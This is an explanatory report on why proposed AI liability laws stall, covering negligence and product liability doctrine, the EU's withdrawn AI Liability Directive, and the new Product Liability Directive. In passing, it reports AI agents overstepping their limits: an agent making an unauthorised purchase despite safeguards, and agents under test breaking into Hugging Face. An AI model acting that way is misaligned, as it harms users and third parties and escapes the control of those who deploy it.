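# Why proposals for special AI liability rules keep stalling in legislatures

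## What AI liability rules are and what it means for one to stall

AI liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm and what an injured person must prove to collect. Few countries have written such rules specifically for AI. In other countries, courts apply general tort law, the part of civil law under which people sue over injuries that do not arise from a broken contract. Since 2020, legislators in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have proposed changing tort law for AI. Most of the broad proposals failed, but some narrow ones passed.

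Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website whether she can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot answers that she can. She takes both for a week and is hospitalized with internal bleeding. The pharmacy runs the chatbot, but a developer licenses the underlying language model to thousands of businesses, including the pharmacy.

### What the injured person must prove

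An injured person ordinarily sues under fault liability, which English-speaking lawyers call negligence. She must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her harm. According to an explainer on Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, lawyers usually divide the claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. An American plaintiff has to show that her account is more than 50 percent likely to be true.

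Duty is the easiest element for her to establish. Negligence law already requires people whose activities pose a foreseeable risk of physical injury to take care, and in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan considers this the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. If the chatbot had caused her only financial loss or distress, duty would be much harder to establish, because American courts recognise a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may therefore have no negligence claim against anyone, even if the developer was careless, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem".

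To prove breach, a plaintiff has to show what a careful company would have done differently, and for AI there are few standards to compare a company's conduct with. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the lack of clear development and deployment standards among the main barriers to such suits. Precautions can also fail without anyone being grossly careless. OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases into its agent Operator, but in February 2025 Operator still spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs.

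The companies hold the test results and internal warnings that might settle the question. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which it withdrew in 2025, rested on the view that opacity, autonomy and complexity can make fault and causation "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to prove. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic about proving breach. When a model behaves outrageously, he expects the plaintiff to find enough evidence to get before a jury. But the cost of finding that evidence lowers the settlement she can expect and may keep her from suing.

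A plaintiff like her has to prove two causal links: that the chatbot's answer caused the bleeding, and that somebody's carelessness caused the answer. A medical expert can testify about the first, but AI makes the second hard to prove. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, so she would have to show that the chatbot would have answered differently if the developer had tested the model properly on drug interactions, or if the pharmacy had restricted it to approved leaflets. A language model contains no list of rules that an expert could search for the faulty one, and it may answer the same question differently on the next attempt. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, describe this "black-box" problem as one that has thwarted some scholars altogether.

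A proven link may still not be enough, because a negligent defendant is liable only for injuries that were a foreseeable result of the breach. Abungu (2026) points out that the unpredictability that lets AI systems find novel solutions also means they may cause harm in ways no human foresaw. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Nobody at either company foresaw this sentence about ibuprofen, but it was easy to foresee that a pharmacy's chatbot would sooner or later give somebody dangerous advice about medicines. The argument that the harm was unforeseeable is therefore weak for the pharmacy, but much stronger for a developer whose general-purpose model is used in a way the developer never advertised or tested.

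She also has to pick a defendant. Many people help design, develop, deploy and operate an AI system, and an outsider may be unable to tell whose mistake it was. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open-source model. If the chatbot gives out wrong health information, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, reached a similar view in July 2026. It thinks developers of general-purpose AI will generally be less exposed to liability when the harm comes from unforeseeable or inadequately tested downstream uses, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

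Claims against the company that deploys an AI system can be fairly simple. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled for him and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The sums were small and the airline was solvent. A patient with a large claim against a small deployer would have more reason to pursue the developer as well.

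Lastly, the companies will blame her, perhaps for ignoring the leaflet in the box. The effect of a plaintiff's own carelessness varies widely across the United States. Haykel counts five jurisdictions where a plaintiff who bears even one percent of the blame recovers nothing and 12 states that reduce the award in proportion to blame. Another 33 reduce the award but deny it entirely once the plaintiff's share of the blame reaches a cut-off, which is 50 percent in 10 of them and 51 percent in 23. South Dakota has its own system. If her losses come to $100,000 and a jury puts exactly half the blame on her, she collects $50,000 in 35 states and nothing in 15 other jurisdictions.

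### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and the textbook example is blasting. Under this rule, the patient would not have to prove breach, or that carelessness led to the chatbot's answer, which is the harder of her two causal links. She would still have to prove that the answer led to the bleeding.

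Several legal scholars want strict liability for AI for roughly this reason. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a model also benefits people other than its developer. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back useful capabilities. Under negligence, a court can weigh those benefits when it decides what care was reasonable.

Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product. Some forms of it are stricter than negligence, and its reach depends on what a legal system counts as a product. No American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan. In England, the strict regime typically covers AI only when it is inside a tangible object. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product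 Liability Directive, changed EU law to count software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The patient would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but nothing about the companies' conduct. Two parts of the directive might still defeat her claim. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, with media files and e-books as examples, and the companies could argue that a chatbot's sentence is information. She could reply that the same passage describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and that a chatbot executes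 by generating sentences. The directive also exempts a maker who proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

### The parts of a rule that legislators can change

The most drastic change is to the standard of care. A legislature can replace negligence with strict liability for some AI systems, as the European Parliament suggested in October 2020. Or it can keep negligence and define reasonable care, so that the jury in the patient's case can compare the developer's testing with that definition.

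A milder change is to the burden of proof, and the Commission listed several ways to make it. Short of strict liability, the strongest is a full reversal, which would require the pharmacy to prove that it was careful. Next come presumptions that the defendant cannot rebut, and then presumptions that it can. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist option. A rebuttable presumption of causation lets a court assume the causal link unless the defendant disproves it. In the patient's case, this would be most useful for linking the carelessness to the answer, once she had proved the carelessness. But the Commission's proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it, because the damage can then be traced to a human act. The patient read the answer and swallowed the pills herself, so her case might well have been excluded.

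American writers have proposed similar tools. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable when a plaintiff shows that she was injured because an AI agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing only that the model clearly malfunctioned, and he wants judges to make that change without a statute.

Disclosure rules let a court order a company to hand over documents about its system. They matter most in Europe, because American plaintiffs can already demand documents once a suit is under way. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court may then order the disclosure that is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets, and it must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. The patient could use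 such an order to get the chatbot's logs and the developer's test results on medical questions.

Legislators can also decide who may be sued. The EU directive allows claims against the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component and, for makers outside the Union, the importer or authorised representative. Each can be liable for the whole sum, so the injured person doesn't have to work out the shares. In the case of the pharmacy's chatbot, the model's developer could be sued as a component maker.

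Lawmakers must also decide who may sue. A private right of action lets an injured person, not only a public authority, sue under a statute. Without one, enforcement usually falls to an attorney general, who may win a penalty that never reaches the injured person. Some rules also exclude certain kinds of victims. Only natural persons can claim under the new Product Liability Directive, whereas the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let companies claim too.

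Liability rules also differ in the kinds of damage they cover. The new Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not allow claims for purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. Some proposals apply only above a high threshold of deaths or financial damage, which would exclude harm to a single patient.

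A cap limits how much a defendant can owe, and a liability shield, or safe harbour, protects a company from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. The EU directive forbids member states from capping what a maker owes. Two American proposals from 2025 would instead shield developers. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Senate, would protect them from liability for their systems' errors when licensed professionals use the systems, provided the developer publishes documentation on matters such as training data, limitations and known failures. If the patient had asked a pharmacist who relied on the model, only the pharmacist would be liable for the mistake. California's SB 813 would give developers a defence in injury suits if a private body, chartered by the state's attorney general, had certified them. Haykel worries that such bodies would compete for clients by being lax, and doubts that the science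 of AI reliability is mature enough to justify protection in advance.

### Which proposals count, and when one has stalled

A proposal counts as a special AI liability rule if it changes who pays, or what someone must prove, because AI is involved. This includes rules that only an attorney general may enforce, such as the catastrophic-harm provisions of California's SB 1047. It also includes liability shields, which move the cost back to the victim or to somebody else, and no-fault compensation funds for AI injuries.

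Laws that only require reports or tests do not count as AI liability rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, both of 2025, require developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Published safety practices may help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, but these laws do not change the rules for deciding lawsuits. The new Product Liability Directive is a borderline case. It does a great deal for people injured by AI, but it changes the law for all software, so it belongs with general liability law rather than special AI rules.

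A proposal can end in several ways:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | The body or legislator that introduced the proposal takes it back before it becomes law. |
| Vetoed | The legislature passes the bill and the governor or president rejects it. |
| Died in committee | The session ends before the committee sends the bill to a vote of the full chamber. |
| Stripped of liability clauses | Legislators delete the provisions on who pays or what must be proved, and the rest of the bill goes on, sometimes into law. |
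| Enacted in narrow form | The bill becomes law with its liability provisions, for one kind of system, victim, harm or defence. |

The first four count as stalls. A bill still before a legislature has not stalled, however slowly it moves, and a narrow law that passes is a success even if its sponsors wanted more.

Under these definitions, some AI liability rules have passed. California enacted two narrow ones in 2025. AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously, and SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Most bills in the US Congress never become law, whatever their subject, so the failure of an AI liability bill there is weak evidence of special resistance. A veto, or the removal of liability clauses from a bill that otherwise passes, is much better evidence, because somebody singled out the proposal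 or its liability provisions. Any explanation of the failures also has to account for the narrow rules that passed, some of them in the same legislatures and within a year or two of the broad ones that failed.

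## The EU's AI Liability Directive and its overlap with product liability

The AI Liability Directive failed partly because the EU was rewriting its product liability law at the same time. Both proposals covered harm from AI systems, and after the new Product Liability Directive passed in 2024, many politicians thought the AI Liability Directive would add little. Whether they were right depends on what each text offered an injured person.

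### From Parliament's request to two proposals

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party. It asked the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, to draft rules on civil liability for AI. Parliament wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and, for other AI, fault-based liability with a lighter burden of proof for claimants.

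The European Commission replied on 28 September 2022 with two proposals. One would replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive and make the makers of defective software strictly liable to the people it injured. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would keep fault liability but make it easier to link the fault to the harm. The Commission considered the two complementary because a fault claim can be brought against anyone who was careless, not only makers and others in the supply chain, and can cover any loss that national law recognises.

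Parliament did not get the strict liability for operators that it wanted, although many respondents to the Commission's public consultation supported it too. The consultation received 233 responses between October 2021 and January 2022. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought it disproportionate. Small and medium-sized firms were more open to an easier burden of proof.

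The Commission sided with the businesses and did not propose strict liability, because national traditions on it differ and the AI products that could endanger the public's lives, health or property were "not yet widely available on the market". It also declined to reverse the burden of proof, because it feared that greater liability would slow innovation and the spread of AI. However, Article 5 would have required the Commission to reconsider strict liability seven years after the directive entered into force, five years after the deadline for national laws.

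The Commission also worried that companies selling across Europe might face 27 different liability regimes, since Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal had all mentioned plans to clarify AI liability in their national strategies. The proposal was a weak remedy because it set only a minimum, so countries could keep rules that favoured claimants more, and it left the meaning of fault and damage to national law.

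### Court-ordered disclosure

The AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, requires companies to document and log how high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, work. It gives injured people no right to see those records. Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive would have let them get the records through a court.

She would first have asked the company. This could be the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, or the business using it, which the European Commission renamed the "deployer" when it updated the text in July 2024 to match the final AI Act. If the company refused, she could have gone to a judge before filing a lawsuit, but she would have had to present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible.

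The judge could then order the company to disclose what was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. The judge also had to weigh trade secrets and could restrict who saw them. Once a lawsuit was under way, the claimant could obtain documents from a company she was not suing, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get them from the defendant. She could also ask the court to order a company to preserve evidence.

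If a defendant disobeyed the court, the court would have presumed a breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption with its own evidence. Refusing the claimant's initial private request would not have triggered the presumption.

Article 3 applied only to high-risk systems. People harmed by other AI systems, including most chatbots, would have had to rely on national procedure.

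### The presumption of a causal link

Article 4 dealt with the link between a defendant's carelessness and the AI system's output. The court had to presume that link if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault had to consist in breaching a duty that directly aimed to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
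2. The circumstances made it reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

The requirement of a relevant duty ruled out paperwork offences, so a provider's failure to file documents with the authorities would not have helped somebody claiming for a physical injury. For the likelihood requirement, the Commission gave the example of a duty to keep an AI system within a certain area. If the defendant broke that duty and the damage happened outside the area, the court could reasonably connect the breach to the damage.

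The proposal allowed a shorter list of possible faults in claims over high-risk systems. A claimant suing a provider had to show a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. A claimant suing a business that used the system could show that the business had ignored the instructions, failed to monitor or suspend the system as instructed, or fed it data irrelevant to its purpose.

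The presumption had several limits. For high-risk systems, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI, it applied only if the court thought the link would be excessively difficult to prove. Private people using AI at home were largely exempt unless they had interfered with how it operated. Any defendant could also rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

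### What the new Product Liability Directive offers instead

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does not require claimants to prove carelessness, and its presumptions are more generous to them than those in the AI Liability Directive were. A court must presume a defect when the defendant withholds evidence, when the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, or when an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage. The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.

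If a claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If she still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure because of technical or scientific complexity, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. According to the preamble, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain what makes an AI system hard to understand. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

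Some provisions fit AI particularly well. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if it came from software, or a missing safety update, within their control.

The revised Product Liability Directive limits who can claim, and for what damage, more than the AI Liability Directive would have. It also leaves disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit or from third parties to national law.

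| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for the claim | The defendant's fault | A defective product |
| Possible defendants | Anyone at fault, including a business that only uses the AI | Makers of the product or its components, importers and some others in the supply chain |
| Possible claimants | People and companies | People only |
| Damage | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, property damage and loss of non-professional data |
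| Disclosure | High-risk AI only, but also before a lawsuit and from third parties | Any product, but only from the other side in a lawsuit |
| What the court may presume | Breach of duty if the defendant withholds evidence; the link from fault to AI output | The defect, the link from defect to damage, or both |
| Room for national differences | Countries could favour claimants more | Countries must apply the same rules, with a few exceptions |

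### A delivery robot and a job application

If a delivery robot's vision software fails to recognise a pedestrian at dusk and the robot drives into her and breaks her wrist, she can sue its maker under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers physical injury. The court could presume a defect, because a robot that runs into somebody under ordinary conditions arguably malfunctions as plainly as a bottle that explodes. It could also presume that the defect caused the injury, because a broken wrist is a typical result of such a defect.

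If the maker denied that the robot had malfunctioned, she could ask the court to order the maker to disclose the robot's logs and test results. She could also sue the company that supplied the vision software, and the importer if the maker was outside the EU. She would not have to find out which engineer made which mistake. The AI Liability Directive would have added almost nothing to her claim.

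The directive would have added something if the robot was sound but the delivery company had misused it, for example by sending it out after dark when the maker had approved it only for daylight. The pedestrian would probably have no product liability claim, since the robot was safe when used as instructed and the delivery company did not make it. She would have to sue the company for fault. Article 4 would then have let the court presume that the company's breach caused the robot's failure to see her, because the instruction protected pedestrians, ignoring it probably contributed to the failure, and the failure caused the collision. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) contained a similar example, in which a delivery drone operator ignored the instructions for use. But even without the presumption, she could persuade a judge fairly easily that a robot built for daylight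 missed her because it was dark. The presumption would have mattered more where the fault lay inside the software.

A job applicant is in a very different position. Suppose an employer buys a screening model that learned from ten years of its industry's hiring decisions and marks down applications from women. A well-qualified woman applies and is rejected. The model is software and therefore a product, and it may well be defective. But under the new Product Liability Directive, discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not trigger liability. She would need something like a medically recognised psychological injury, which most rejected applicants do not have.

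She has rights under EU equality law, which prohibits sex discrimination in hiring and shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. Her difficulty is getting those facts. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that equality law gave Galina Meister, a software developer in Germany, no right to know whether the company that rejected her had hired someone else. The court added that a complete refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer.

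The AI Liability Directive would have helped with this, and recruitment software was another of the Commission's examples. Before suing, the applicant could have asked the employer and the developer for records of the training data and bias tests, and asked a court to order disclosure if they refused. If the records showed that the data fell short of the AI Act's standards, the court could have presumed that this lowered her score. The directive would not have created a new right to compensation, so she would still have based her claim on equality law or national law.

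The directive's exclusion for AI that only gives advice might have defeated her claim. The directive applied if the model rejected her automatically, but probably not if a recruiter looked at the score and then turned her down. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, so many law-abiding employers would have had a recruiter involved and could have argued that the directive did not apply. She could have answered that a recruiter who approves every score without reading the application makes no assessment, but the directive's text did not settle that question.

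### Whether the AI Liability Directive was redundant

Parliament suspended work on the AI Liability Directive until it had finished the AI Act. But it approved the Product Liability Directive on 12 March 2024, and that directive became law that October. Some law firms have confused the two. *EU AI Liability Directive*, by the British firm Wiggin, reports that Parliament adopted the AI Liability Directive in March 2024. The Commission numbered the two proposals 495 and 496 in the same year, which may explain the mistake.

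The AI Liability Directive never came to a vote in the full Parliament. Parliament's record of the file lists committee discussions and a hearing in the legal affairs committee, which had put Voss in charge of the text. He planned to publish his draft report in June 2025, with a committee vote in January 2026 and a plenary vote a month later, but the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal in February 2025.

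Sasdelli, an adviser at the law firm Bird & Bird, writes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that EU governments had generally shown little interest in the directive since 2022. Sasdelli adds that people questioned the need for AI liability rules once the EU was extending product liability to software. Poland was more interested and wanted to continue when it held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2025.

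Parliament's internal market committee, which advised the legal affairs committee, called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and recommended rejecting it. The EPP, the liberal Renew Europe and the right-wing Patriots for Europe backed that opinion. The EPP wanted an assessment before any new legislation, which put it at odds with its own member Voss. He had shared the worry about overlap in July 2024, but thought the new Product Liability Directive had enough "loopholes" to justify a separate law. Businesses had already asked for narrow measures in the 2021 consultation, though they accepted that uncertainty about liability was a problem.

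Other opponents rely on the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, repeatedly argued at a Dublin summit in October 2026 that the Act was enough to handle the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, told Parliament the same month that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. This is a weak argument about compensation. The Act provides for checks and fines, and the Commission itself wrote in 2022 that such requirements "do not provide individual relief" to the injured.

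The argument that product liability law makes a separate AI liability directive unnecessary is largely correct for consumers with physical injuries. A pedestrian with a broken wrist, for example, gets more from the new Product Liability Directive than she would have from the AI Liability Directive. The Product Liability Directive leaves gaps for claims against businesses that use AI but don't make it, claims by companies, and claims for discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial loss.

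Incidents in 2026 exposed another gap in liability, for AI that a developer is still testing. That summer, according to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies cannot claim under the new Product Liability Directive, and even an individual harmed by such a test might fail, because a maker is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

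The AI Liability Directive would have let a company sue. But a system under test might not have counted as high-risk, and Article 3 would then have given the company no access to the developer's records. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, now wants a liability law that explicitly covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who worked on the withdrawn directive for his group, is also calling for a new European law.

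Some scholars thought there was a gap but doubted that the directive filled it. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, argues in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that the Commission ignored the basic difficulty of finding someone at fault. When an opaque medical AI system harms a patient, it may be unclear whether anybody was careless. Without fault there is no claim, and a presumption that starts from fault is useless. Duffourc expects national courts to adapt their own fault rules and thinks harmonisation might work better if it were based on their experience.

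On 19 September 2024, the European Parliamentary Research Service published a complementary impact assessment of the proposal at the request of Parliament's legal affairs committee. The law professor Philipp Hacker, who wrote it, recommended extending the directive beyond the AI Act's high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and combining fault liability with some strict liability. He also recommended turning the directive into a regulation on liability for all software. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive depends on 27 national laws.

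These changes would have met several of the objections. A law for all software would have matched the scope of the new Product Liability Directive, and courts would not have had to decide whether a program counted as AI. Including general-purpose models would have extended the rules to companies whose systems other businesses build on. But the study recommended a more ambitious law when most governments saw little need for the original, more modest proposal. When the legal affairs committee discussed the proposal in December 2024, its members disagreed on whether the EU should harmonise fault liability for AI at all.

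The passage of the new Product Liability Directive probably hurt the AI Liability Directive more than the extent of their overlap would suggest. The new directive covered the victims who are easiest to picture, such as people with injuries or damaged homes. The people it left out, like the job applicant, had less visible losses, which governments could more comfortably leave to national courts.

### How far the new Product Liability Directive has got

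Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December, a cut-off that a correction published in May 2026 moved by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Older software may still come under the new rules later, because the preamble treats a substantial update, or a substantial change through an AI system's continuous learning, as a new release.

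Many countries will probably miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted three that had finished by late summer. Hungary passed its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. Twelve more had drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but had not published a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly visible progress.

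Germany has since moved to update its product liability law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a vote on the bill in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for 8 October. The Bundestag passed it that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that German consumers can expect the law to cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

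Delay matters to injured people because an EU directive binds governments, and an individual generally cannot enforce it against a private company. If the robot struck the pedestrian in a country that had not yet implemented the directive, the court would apply the old national rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as it could. Her claim would then depend on how far those rules allowed the court to use presumptions and treat software as a product.

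National laws will also differ more than the directive's uniform approach suggests. Finland will continue to deny makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive allows it to. Germany keeps that defence, except for genetic engineering. The proposals in Finland and Sweden use softer wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases, so claimants there may find the presumption easier to invoke against the maker of an AI system. The directive does not expressly permit that variation, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

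## Competitiveness and the withdrawal of the EU directive

The European Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on the text. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, also said the withdrawal would make Europe more competitive, which assumes that new liability rules hold companies back. Critics suspected that American pressure or industry lobbying was behind the decision.

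### From the Draghi report to the withdrawal

In September 2024, three months after the European elections, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He wrote that the EU's stance towards technology companies "hampers innovation", and counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Europe also had far less private investment in AI than the United States, about $8 billion compared with $67 billion in 2023, according to *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025). Ursula von der Leyen, who began her second term as Commission president that December, promised simpler rules for business.

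Meanwhile, Parliament was only starting work on the directive. Axel Voss, who was in charge of the text, published his timetable on 21 January 2025 and opened a six-week consultation on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025).

The Commission's work programme for the year included a list of old proposals to withdraw. A campaign group published a draft of the programme's annexes in the week before the Commission adopted them, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission's Work Programme for 2025*. In this draft of the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), the AI Liability Directive is number 57 on the list of pending proposals. It is not among the 28 marked for withdrawal, although a note above the withdrawal list said the Commission would add more.

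At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, the US vice president, JD Vance, said that foreign governments would be making "a terrible mistake" if they imposed tighter rules on American technology companies, CBS News reported. He criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but did not mention the liability directive. Von der Leyen told the summit that the EU had to "cut red tape".

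The European Commission published the final programme that evening, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. The Commission now planned to withdraw 37 proposals, including the AI Liability Directive. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

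Parliament and the governments had six months to object. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said the Commission might keep a proposal if legislators promised to do extensive work on it (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). A week later, the party coordinators on Parliament's internal market committee voted to keep working on AI liability. But in May the same committee recommended rejecting the directive.

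The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). A spokesperson had confirmed it at the end of July, after the Commission had, by its own account, considered the objections.

Parliament could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), thought the court would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission had failed to justify it. On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, against suing, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). The margin overstates how many members supported the withdrawal. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi,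 2025) reports that the centre-right firmly opposed suing, while progressives gave up on this lawsuit to avoid harming their case in another.

### The Commission, Parliament and the lobbies

Virkkunen defended the withdrawal before the legal affairs committee on 9 April 2025. She argued that the directive would not have created uniform rules because each country would have implemented it differently (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). She preferred regulations to directives, and wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully and simplify its existing digital laws before proposing new ones.

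As she said, the directive would have left national differences in place, but the Commission also left them in place by withdrawing it without proposing a regulation instead.

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and said that 27 national liability systems would suffocate European start-ups and smaller firms, to the benefit of large technology companies. He also rejected the comparison with other digital regulation, since companies have to comply with the AI Act before anything goes wrong, whereas the liability directive would have applied only once an AI system had caused harm. On 7 April he and the Social Democrat Brando Benifei wrote to the Commission that legislators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them.

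Nannini reports that a LinkedIn post by Voss attacking the withdrawal disappeared within 24 hours, and assumes that the EPP's leadership had put pressure on him. If so, the pressure had little effect, since Voss was still criticising the decision in April.

Virkkunen and Voss probably overestimated how much the directive would have helped businesses. Frattone points out that it would have changed only procedure, so companies would still have needed lawyers in each country. She concludes that the withdrawal hurt victims more than firms. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that differences between national regimes do not usually lead to massively different outcomes.

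The technology industry mostly argued that the new Product Liability Directive already covered the problem. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal and urged the Commission to review its other pending proposals. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on the internal market committee, said that product liability and national tort law gave consumers enough ways to claim compensation. Consumer groups disagreed, and in April 2025 they and other civil society organisations asked Virkkunen for new rules to fill "legal gaps".

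Voss told the IAPP that pressure from industry lobbyists was the likely reason for the Commission's "sudden U-turn", but he did not name a company or a meeting. The documented lobbying on this proposal consists of ordinary activity such as companies' answers to the Commission's consultation and public statements by trade associations. It shows that industry got what it asked for, but not that its requests caused the withdrawal.

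Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, asked the Commission for documents about the withdrawal of the AI liability directive and of a proposed regulation on patents, noting that both decisions followed a meeting between von der Leyen and Vance in Paris. Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that Wölken got no answer and sued in the EU's General Court in July 2025. His lawsuit was about access to documents, so winning it would not bring the directive back.

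### What governments objected to

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains comments that 14 governments wrote at the request of the Council's Hungarian presidency. Several governments doubted that the directive would help victims, and most of their objections were legal, not about competitiveness.

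France wanted to stop negotiating the directive. French judges can already order a company to hand over evidence, even before a trial, and can presume a causal link between a fault and the damage. France thought the directive's many exceptions would confuse people and might make it harder for victims to get fair compensation. It also noted that the text was out of date, because since 2022 the AI Act had gained duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the directive did not cover those developers.

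Belgium thought the presumption of causation would sometimes be useless. If a business failed to monitor a high-risk AI system that produced a harmful output, it could easily show that the output would have occurred anyway, because monitoring usually starts after the output. Belgium also asked why victims of low-risk systems should get less help. It would have preferred to put special rules for AI into the Product Liability Directive.

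Czechia said it was hard to judge whether the rules were necessary without experience of such cases. Czech law already holds some defendants liable without fault, including for damage caused by vehicles or business operations. Czechia feared that a special rule on fault would draw attention away from these more generous options.

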